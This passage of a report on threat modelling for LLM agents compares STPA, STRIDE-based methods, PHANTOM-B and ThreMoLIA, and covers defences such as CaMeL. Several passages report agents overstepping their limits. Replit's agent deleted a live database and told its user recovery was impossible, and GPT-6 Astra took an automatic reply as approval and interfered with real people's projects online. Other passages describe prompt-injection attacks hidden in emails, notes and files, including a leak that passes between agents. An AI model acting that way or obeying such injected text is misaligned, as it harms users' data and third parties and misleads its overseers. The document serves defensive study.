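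Asking for approval did not reliably prevent the attacks either. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always replied with the same automatic message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A threat model that listed "agent asks before acting" as a safeguard would have been wrong, even though Astra usually asked, because nobody was there to answer.

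OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in its tests of browsing and office tasks. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but it doesn't contradict AISI's, because the same model can be more careful with office files and less careful after hours of failing at a hacking challenge. The office tests are closer to Lemkin's case, although he used a different, much older agent.

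### Where threat modelling goes wrong

Threat modelling fails most obviously at the second of Shostack's four questions, "What can go wrong?", because many methods for answering it begin with an adversary. The attack trees for the healthcare assistant, for example, start from an attacker's goals, so they don't cover an agent that is trying to finish its user's task. The question itself doesn't mention an attacker, so a team could still answer that the agent might delete the database.

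STRIDE does better because it lets the analyst classify an effect without knowing the motive. Deleting Lemkin's data was tampering, and also denial of service for anyone who needed the data. The invented identities in AISI's runs were spoofing. When an agent acts beyond its task, that can also count as elevation of privilege, although Replit's agent already had the technical right to delete the data and lacked only Lemkin's permission. The usual remedies for tampering, such as encrypted connections and stronger logins, would not have helped, because the command came from an authorised account.

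*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts and argues that a breach should include harmful behaviour even when no security rule has been broken. It recommends a cause-and-effect analysis of the whole system as well as a threat model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the example of an agent that is asked to clear out old files and deletes active ones because they match the word "old". An analyst who has read that example is more likely to think of the database, but a list helps only with mistakes that somebody has already written down.

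AISI's case also involves the fourth question, whether the team did a good job. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable.

### How far an imagined attacker helps

NCC Group's Models-As-Threat-Actors method gives the analyst an adversary to name even when no real one exists. It would have worked well for AISI, because an attacker in the agent's place, with an open internet connection, could obviously contact strangers and interfere with their projects. The analyst would therefore have questioned the connection before the first run.

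NCC Group's rule works less well for the Replit case. It compares what the model can access with what the person controlling its input is allowed to access. Lemkin controlled the input and was entitled to delete his own database, so the design passes. The rule limits what an attacker can gain through the model, but it doesn't protect a user from an agent that misuses the user's own permissions.

Imagining an attacker also leads analysts to look for harmful things the agent might do, but some harm comes from things it fails to do. For example, an analyst thinking about theft and sabotage may never consider that the agent could change a set of records without first copying them as it should.

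### Hazard analysis in five steps

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents that nobody intended, and one of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods cover parts that break, while STPA also covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The analyst starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

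Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its customer database, so that staff can ask it to correct addresses, merge duplicate entries and delete the records of customers who left long ago. The analyst begins with the losses, the outcomes the company wants to avoid, which here are the permanent loss of customer records and decisions based on false ones.

She then identifies the hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the live database lacks records the company still needs. She reverses this to get a constraint: the database must always contain those records. She can add a second constraint for when the first fails, for example that a person must be able to restore the records without the agent's help. Lemkin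 needed this when his agent reported that recovery was impossible.

The third step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The employee instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, the database returns results, and the agent reports to the employee. A data-flow diagram would have most of the same arrows, but this drawing shows clearly that the employee's only information about the database comes from the agent's reports.

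In the fourth step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Limit that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give a command that is needed | It fails to save a copy before a large change | The database saves a copy itself |
| It gives a command that causes a hazard | It deletes live records while changes are frozen | The database refuses deletions from the agent's account until a named person ends the freeze |
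| It gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It deletes a duplicate customer before moving that customer's orders | The database refuses to delete a customer who still has orders |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It updates half a batch of addresses, or keeps deleting after the 40 approved records are gone | The database applies the whole batch or none of it, and code stops deletions at 40 |

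Finally, she works out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could happen. The agent might delete live records during a freeze because the application shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction. The live and test databases might have similar names. A query might time out and return nothing, so the agent treats a full table as empty. Or the agent might ask for approval and receive an automatic reply, as Astra did.

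Each of these causes has its own remedy, but the model may also choose the wrong command in one run out of a thousand when nothing else has changed. The analyst can't remove that cause by improving the prompt or renaming a database. A database that rejects the deletion protects the data whatever the cause, and she doesn't need to know how often each cause occurs. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to another type of machine learning, accordingly describes STPA as a worst-case analysis.

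That also means STPA doesn't rank what it finds, and the lists grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. An agent that writes its own database queries has no fixed list of commands, so the analyst has to group its commands into types such as "change" and "delete".

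The control structure can also be incomplete. If AISI had drawn a control structure in which its agents controlled only the simulated network, an analyst using STPA would have missed the same actions as with an attacker-based method. The analyst therefore needs to know everything the agent's permissions allow.

### What studies of language models have found

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an LLM agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, revealing what the appointment is for. There is no attacker, and the agent needs all three tools to do its job.

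The researchers ask what matters to each affected person and define a possible loss for each answer. The user values privacy, so one requirement is that emails leave out private details. The other people at the meeting value hearing news promptly, so another requirement is that the agent tells all of them about every change. An analyst looking for data theft would probably have found the first requirement but not the second, which concerns an email that the agent fails to send.

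Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that code outside the agent enforces. The code blocks private data from reaching the email tool and requires a message to each participant after every change. The user has to confirm doubtful cases. To check the rules, the researchers wrote a simplified model of the system and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a leak without the rules but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify everyone with the rules in place.

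This result covers the simplified model, not a working agent, and the researchers had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls. The rules also depend on correct labels, so the code will let the appointment's title through if nobody has marked it as private.

Hazards can also come from changes to the model, not only from the agent's own commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines a system in which LLMs call other programs, and applies a checklist of unsafe actions to the data scientists who modify those LLMs. Even a well-meant change, with no attacker involved, can alter how the application behaves in every later run.

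*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses an LLM to carry out safety analyses. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, governing instructions that change between runs, and a report emailed before its errors are resolved. Only one of the hazards listed, a tampered description that steers the analysis, suggests an attacker. The changing instructions matter particularly for non-deterministic systems, because a team unaware of the change might attribute the different results to the model's randomness.

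### Were the permissions simply too broad?

One could argue that these incidents don't call for a new kind of analysis, because following the old advice to grant only the access a task needs would have prevented both. Replit's agent should not have been able to delete a live database, and AISI gave hacking agents an open internet connection with the filters off. AISI partly agrees, since it says its own choices enabled the behaviour to some degree and is now adding finer network controls. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, but the September tests suggest that a clearer instruction would have reduced the problem without removing it, so a network block is the stronger remedy.

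Removing an excessive permission is the right remedy, as the objection says, but somebody first has to recognise that the permission is excessive. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that it could test them under the conditions a human attacker would have. It did not foresee that the agents would use the connection to target real people. The permission looked reasonable because the list of things that could go wrong was incomplete, and the purpose of threat modelling is to complete that list.

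Removing permissions can't prevent every harmful action. The calendar agent needs to read events and send email to do its job. The database agent has to delete records if its job is to remove duplicates, and a permission check can't tell whether two customers called J. Smith are the same person. The company can cap the number of deletions, and keep copies of deleted records for a month so that an employee can restore any the agent deleted by mistake.

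## Three threat modelling methods compared on one company's system

Analysts usually look for problems such as excessive permissions by working from a list of threats. Researchers have published several methods that supply such lists for AI systems. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three of these methods to one company's system and compared the results. The researchers work at Hamburg University of Technology and the German company CREATUM.

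### The system and the choice of methods

The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It also registers customers and displays dashboards. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The company rents its model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

The researchers call the LLM components agents, but in the diagram each email follows a route that the developers fixed in advance. The study therefore can't show how well the methods work for an agent that chooses its own tools, as the GitHub agent did.

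The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, in June 2025 and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 8 by reading the full texts. They wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and had already been through a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case study requirement and added a third.

The study accepted only papers from established academic venues, which left out industry guidance such as MAESTRO. It also didn't apply plain STRIDE for comparison, so its claim that STRIDE is insufficient for the new risks is untested.

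### How each method works

Researchers at Ericsson wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) for 6G mobile networks, which they expect to offer AI as a service. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and sorts the system's assets into data, models, environment and processes. For each group, the method lists STRIDE threats and possible safeguards. It also includes attacks from machine learning research, such as membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether its training data included a particular record.

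*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. The method starts with a ready-made diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The analyst deletes the steps that a project doesn't use, adds any that are missing and attaches attacks from a list of nine types to each remaining step. She can then relate the attacks to STRIDE.

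Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn on an application that identifies New Zealand species from photographs and another that detects damaged roads. Neither takes text prompts, so prompt injection didn't apply. The Hamburg study therefore tested a part of the method that these cases hadn't covered.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a free program designed to automate some of this work. The user first names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data. She then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The program looks up each asset in public catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS, and suggests threats and safeguards. She decides which are relevant.

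In an earlier experiment, four experts identified 44 threats to a medical data platform by hand. ThreatFinderAI's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44. Seven people with no security background then used the program on the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat.

However, the user's first choices can lead them to miss a threat. In another case, a law firm was considering an LLM that would draft letters from customer records and case files. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal and set aside the case files, because they came from an outside service and weren't critical. The final list had three threats: sensitive data in the prompt, sensitive data in the output and theft from the customer database. It omitted instructions hidden in a case file, although these could make the model reveal customer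 data.

ThreatFinderAI can also estimate losses. Experts give a range for the number of incidents and another for the cost of each, and the program simulates 100,000 outcomes. The law firm expected to lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The program's pessimistic estimate was 2.67 million francs, although five losses at the highest cost would total only 2.5 million. The pessimistic estimates for the other two risks also exceeded the highest number of incidents multiplied by the highest cost. If the experts were 90–95% confident in their ranges, as they stated, a fifth of the simulations shouldn't exceed these totals. The inputs were also judgements, since nobody had measured how often the model would leak data.

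### What the methods found

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied all three methods to the four processes that involve an LLM and to the data flows in and out of them. They compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10, which OWASP replaced in August 2026. One category, weaknesses in how some systems search documents, didn't apply.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
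|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption, where requests use up computing power or money | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output unchecked | Not found | Not found | Not found |
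| Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four. The analysis of the healthcare assistant used STRIDE and found prompt injection, so the absence of that threat here doesn't prove that STRIDE is unsuitable. ADMIn also classifies prompt injection under STRIDE's elevation of privilege category.

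The supply-chain gap matters to a company that rents its model and runs on other companies' services. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has symbols for things like third-party software libraries. To find excessive agency, an analyst also has to know what each component is allowed to do, and a list of attacks on models doesn't include that.

### One email followed through all three

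Suppose a customer adds a line to an email telling any system that reads it to record the customer's market share as 40%. After another step validates the email, for example by checking that it isn't a duplicate, the email-processing step extracts data from it and passes the data on with a status message.

| Part of the system | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
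| The validated email | Poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| The email-processing step | Poisoning, disclosure | Poisoning, prompt injection | Prompt injection, disclosure |
| The extracted data | None | Disclosure | Poisoning, disclosure |
| The status message | None | None | None |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI would each give an analyst a direct reason to ask about the hidden line. With the AI-as-a-Service framework, she might still ask about it when considering evasion attacks, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour, a description that fits the hidden line fairly well. The researchers mapped threats to OWASP categories conservatively, so the framework's missing entry partly reflects how they distinguished evasion from prompt injection.

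ThreatFinderAI has the most useful entry for the next step, because it marks the extracted data as open to poisoning. If the system uses the false 40% in a report, the customer's instruction has affected a process that never read the email. But none of the methods raised improper output handling, so the analyst herself would have to think of checking the figure against another source.

The word "validated" could also mislead her. A check for duplicates doesn't make a stranger's text trustworthy, and neither did Copilot's injection classifier. The researchers left the status message out of the disclosure threats because in principle it contains nothing sensitive. Leaving it out is safe if code limits the message to a few fixed values such as "processed" and "failed". If the model writes the message freely, a hidden instruction could make the model include customer data.

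### What the comparison can show

The researchers studied one system and judged coverage against one list. A method got credit for a category even if it barely touched on the threat, and got no credit for useful threats outside the list. Nobody attacked the system to find out which threats were real. The study therefore doesn't show how many serious flaws each method missed, or how much time a team would waste on false ones.

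Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods, and ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including effort. They based their ratings on a report that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list. They hadn't used any of the methods themselves, so their ratings may partly repeat what they had read. Their comments are more informative. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and others wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the team's task-tracking system.

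The researchers also didn't run the system repeatedly, so their results show gaps in threat lists, not the effect of variation. The methods would have left the same five categories uncovered if the model had given the same answer every time. Even when a method lists prompt injection, the company can't learn from it whether the hidden line works in 1% of runs or 90%.

### PHANTOM-B: an extra list for the same diagram

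If the main problem is incomplete lists, a team could keep its diagrams and add a better list. Shostack takes this position with PHANTOM-B, a set of eight prompts for the parts of a system that use an LLM. The team still applies STRIDE to the whole system. The market-report system might give these answers:

| Prompt | What the team looks for | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ways to put instructions into the model's input | A customer hides one in a PDF |
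| Hallucination | Output that conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | A report gives a sales figure that no record contains |
| Anthropomorphization | People treating the model as a thinking being | A developer expects it to keep a secret out of loyalty |
| Non-explainability | Results that nobody can account for | The company can't tell a customer why a report omitted its product |
| Training issues | Accidental or deliberate faults in the training data | The model repeats false claims that somebody planted online |
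| Over-reliance | Results that people accept without oversight | Reports go to customers before anyone reads them |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary safeguards that the team skipped | Nobody has updated the software that opens PDFs |
| Biases | Unfair or skewed output | Reports favour well-known brands |

Shostack intends the prompts to start a discussion, so a team doesn't need to decide which prompt a threat belongs to. He leaves out defences because they change faster than threats do. He also leaves out threats to companies that train models, since a company that only calls a model can't change its training data, though it can consider the quality of that data when choosing a model.

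Dandy explains that the list is so short because engineers who spent an afternoon on longer catalogues kept finding threats they already knew from STRIDE and lost interest.

In principle, PHANTOM-B covers some of the threats that the three academic methods missed. Its hallucination heading corresponds to misinformation. Shostack's account of over-reliance includes models that can do whatever their login credentials allow, which is close to excessive agency. Supply-chain flaws and improper output handling would probably come under missing security engineering, but Shostack calls that heading a catch-all, and it helps only if the team already knows what to look for. Broad headings also make it easy to claim afterwards that a threat was covered.

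*Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) goes further than the evidence in claiming that instructions of the form "don't do X" tend to backfire. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, telling GPT-6 Astra that anything not listed was out of scope sharply reduced its attempted attacks.

PHANTOM-B covers variation between runs only briefly. Under non-explainability, Shostack notes that engineers may struggle to reproduce an output when debugging. None of the list's prompts covers how often something goes wrong. Shostack's firm developed the list with large cloud companies and global banks. He calls it validated, but the firm hasn't published figures on the flaws the list helped these companies find.

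### ThreMoLIA: using an LLM to write the threat model

Jedrzejewski and colleagues argue instead that dynamic and non-deterministic LLM components "necessitate a new or adapted threat modeling method", and they propose a tool called ThreMoLIA.

ThreMoLIA collects design documents, diagrams, earlier threat models and monitoring data from the running application. When someone asks for a threat model, it retrieves the most relevant documents and adds them to a prompt, and an LLM writes the threat model. If the developers later add a component, ThreMoLIA writes a new version for the team to review. This could help with an agent like the GitHub one, whose user can connect new tools after the review, provided that ThreMoLIA is notified of the change.

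Because an LLM writes the threat model, the threat model can also vary between runs. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of listing each of ten real threats. If these chances are independent, a single run has only about an 11% chance of listing all ten. Combining the lists from three runs raises that chance to 92%, but it also adds more false threats and doesn't help with threats the LLM never lists.

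Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to check each threat model instead. The tool first checks that the output has the format the user requested. It then tests metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the output should change when the input changes. Testers use such rules when they have no correct answer to compare the output with. For example, renaming a database shouldn't remove a threat, and connecting it to the internet shouldn't shorten the list of threats. The tool combines the results into a health score, and the user can revise the prompt if the score is poor.

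If a threat disappears after the database is renamed, the cause may be the new name or the random choice of tokens. To distinguish between them, the tool would also have to run the original description several times. The researchers also acknowledge that they lack established measures of a threat model's quality, which they need before they can write good rules.

Accuracy, one measure they are considering, is the share of threats that the tool correctly lists or leaves out. If 10 of the 100 threats in a catalogue apply to an application, a tool that lists nothing still scores 90%. A team would learn more from the share of applicable threats that the tool lists and the share of its listed threats that apply.

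The first trial used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo with vague instructions. The model responded with questions about which threat catalogue to use and whether to cover the whole application or one component. These questions showed that it could refer to the catalogues, but not that it could apply them well. Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned a further evaluation at Ericsson, in a project due to run until the end of 2026.

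*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (May 2026) addresses the lack of a benchmark by comparing threat models with the known weaknesses of deliberately vulnerable applications. This is a stricter test than the Hamburg study's because the applications actually contain the flaws. It can measure the effect of variation only if some of those flaws depend on what a language model does in a particular run.

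### What each side would need to show

The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack concedes that traditional threat models weren't designed to catch some behaviour of generative AI. ThreMoLIA starts with an ordinary data-flow diagram, follows Shostack's earlier guidance and can use STRIDE. If "adapted" includes adding a new list of threats, PHANTOM-B is already an adapted method.

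They still disagree about whether non-determinism itself requires a change. ThreMoLIA's checks don't settle this, because they deal with variation in the document the tool writes, not in the application the document describes. ThreMoLIA lists the probability that an attack succeeds as a possible measure, but doesn't explain how the tool would find it.

Shostack would need to show that teams using ordinary diagrams, STRIDE and his eight prompts find the serious flaws in real applications about as well as teams using a newer method. Jedrzejewski and colleagues would need to show that competent teams using the older methods keep missing certain flaws, that ThreMoLIA finds them, and that variation between runs is the reason. If the tool found more flaws only because its catalogue was longer, that wouldn't prove their point.

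A fair test could plant two kinds of flaw in an application. Some would appear in every run, such as a search function that can open every customer's records. Others would appear only in some runs, such as a model that usually asks for approval before sending a report but skips the request one time in fifty. If teams using the older methods missed both kinds equally often, variation between runs would probably not be the reason they missed them. The testers should also ask each team how often it expects each flaw to occur, because a team that lists the skipped approval but expects it once in a million runs may decide not to fix it.

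## CaMeL and other designs that limit what the model can decide

If an application's design rules out a threat, the team doesn't have to estimate how often it will occur. One way to rule out a threat is to follow NCC Group's principle of keeping untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a complete system, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

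*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three main parts. A planning model, the "privileged LLM", receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has returned data. A reading model, the "quarantined LLM", extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

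### One request through CaMeL

Suppose the staff assistant uses CaMeL, and an employee types "Send the cleaning contract to the new site manager. Her address is in Tuesday's meeting notes." The planning model might write the simplified program below. As the interpreter runs the program, it labels each value with its source and who may read it.

| Line of the program | Where the result came from | Who may read it |
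|---|---|---|
| `notes = find_file("Tuesday meeting notes")` | A shared file that an outside supplier can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address = extract("site manager's email", notes)` | The notes, through the reading model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `contract = find_file("cleaning contract")` | The company's contracts folder | The facilities team |
| `send_email(address, contract)` | – | – |

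Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function written for the email tool. The policy receives the proposed call with its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Suppose it allows a file to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it. The site manager belongs to the facilities team, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose the supplier adds a line to the notes telling any assistant to send him the salary file too. In an ordinary agent, the model that chooses the next tool call would read that line. In CaMeL, only the reading model receives it, and that model has to return an email address to the interpreter. No line of the program opens the salary file, so the worst the reading model can do is return the wrong address.

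The supplier could attempt this by writing that the manager's address has changed to the supplier's. The program would run the same four lines and try to send him the contract. His address would pass a format check, but the policy blocks the email because he isn't allowed to read the contract. CaMeL needs the labels as well as the two models because separating the models doesn't protect the values passed to a tool.

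The policy can also block legitimate requests. If nobody has added the new manager to the facilities team yet, the interpreter does not send her the contract until the employee approves the email or someone updates the permissions.

### What holds in every run

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee "control-flow integrity", which means the application can only follow a program based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a new one. CaMeL's other guarantee is that the interpreter applies the policies to every tool call.

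The planning model can write a different program each time it is given the same task, just as ordinary agents can take different steps, but the interpreter puts the same limits on every program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared plans for the same task on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average similarity was 0.39 on AgentDojo, the test bed CAISI used for its hijacking tests, and 0.04 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

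An analyst can therefore make some claims about the staff assistant without measuring anything, but not others.

| Claim in the threat model | True in every run? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The notes can't add a tool call that the program lacks | Yes | Trusted request and tool descriptions; a correct interpreter |
| The contract can't go to someone who may not read it | Yes | A correct policy, correct labels and a correct interpreter |
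| The contract goes to the person the employee meant | No | True notes; a reading model that finds the right address |
| The program does what the employee asked | No | A planning model that writes the right program |

The first claim can be true and still give no protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran next. The attacker didn't need to add a step because the program already contained every step they might want. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

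CaMeL also makes the substantial assumption that the user's request can be trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker could trick an employee into submitting a malicious prompt, for example through a phishing message. They suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, which would add a probabilistic control in front of CaMeL's deterministic ones.

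### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They repeated every combination three times with two models. The last column excludes the attacked runs that didn't finish.

| Policies | Model | Tasks solved without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
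| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of solved tasks by almost half. These scores are rough because there were only 16 different tasks. The 95% interval around 18 out of 48 is about 11% to 64%.

Few attacks succeeded even without policies, partly because of how the benchmark works. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a program for that task would not normally contain. Someone who asks for a summary of recent transactions gets a program with no payment in it, so a hidden instruction to send money can't trigger one. Only the other 47 pairs test whether the policies work.

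Tallam and Miller of SentinelAI wrote in mid-2025 that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Their citation for the figure leads to a different paper, so the reruns are better evidence. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in the CaMeL researchers' own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document instructed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the quotation as a successful attack.

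CaMeL also uses more tokens. In the computer-use tests, Foerster and colleagues found that it used 1.88 times as many as the unprotected agent. Fides, a similar design that returns to the planning model after every step with the tool results hidden, used 29.6 times as many.

### When protected agents call each other

A company may divide its work among several agents and protect each one with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, but had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

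The database agent and the coordinating agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treats any such message as a trusted request from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

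The policies were off in this test, and a policy on outgoing email might have stopped the leak. Even so, an analyst who checked each agent separately and marked it as protected would have missed the fault. To find it, she would have needed to ask whose text each message could contain, as she would for two ordinary agents.

The proposed remedy splits each message into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the split messages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test can't show what CaMeL added for that model.

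On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that the restrictions hinder better models less. Splitting the messages lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, also worked on this study and on the computer-use tests, so neither is fully independent.

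### Six patterns with different amounts of freedom

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this standard with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

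| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence | What can still vary between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the request itself is untrusted | Which action the model picks |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of those calls | The plan and the contents of each call |
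| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | The answer for that document | Each answer and the wording of the final result |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and a model with tools refers to the results only by name | The values behind the names | The tool calls and the extracted values |
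| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary code runs it | The values and the choice between existing branches | The program and the values |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action based on the request; the answer, if the retrieved data are hostile | The action and the wording of the answer |

A customer service chatbot could use the action-selector pattern if it only has to link customers to their last order or the page for changing a password. This pattern is the safest against instructions hidden in data, because the model never reads that data. It is also the least flexible, because the developers have to think of every action in advance.

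With plan-then-execute, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would plan to read the calendar and send one email. A malicious calendar entry couldn't add another email, but it could change the text of the planned one. Similarly, a planted instruction could make a file assistant move private files to a public network drive, even if its plan allows only commands that find and move files. The analyst therefore has to check what each planned tool could do with hostile arguments, even if the tool looks harmless.

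Map-reduce limits the damage from each document. In the researchers' example, an assistant looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same by submitting a fake one. The model may also overlook a genuine invoice in some runs, which the pattern does not prevent.

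Context-minimisation deals with hostile users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message, including those instructions, from the prompt before the model writes a reply from the query's results.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a pattern depends on its task. An email assistant rarely needs to choose its tools based on a stranger's message, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to lose little from choosing them in advance. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more if the model never sees the query results, because it normally uses them to decide whether to write another query.

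### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, partly inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta, is simpler because it doesn't require an interpreter or a policy for each tool. A team only checks that no unsupervised agent combines untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to act or communicate externally.

A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so the user must confirm every booking. It may open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. That restriction would have blocked the data leak in EchoLeak, where the model added confidential data to the address of an image. A research assistant may visit any website but runs in a browser without the user's logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent may change live systems but reads only material filtered by author.

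An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, loses the ability to communicate, and then gets access to internal systems. Its prompt may still contain a stranger's text at that point, so the team also has to remove the agent's ability to change those systems.

Meta's rule is less precise than CaMeL's labels. The assistant that sends the cleaning contract has all three properties, so it would need the employee, or another reliable check, to approve its actions under Meta's rule. CaMeL can send the contract without approval if the policy allows that recipient. Meta also says that its rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes.

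### Losing fewer tasks

A strict policy blocks many legitimate tasks because they need untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the amount and the account number have to come from the bill. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that lets the planning model state which untrusted values the program may use before the model has seen any of the data.

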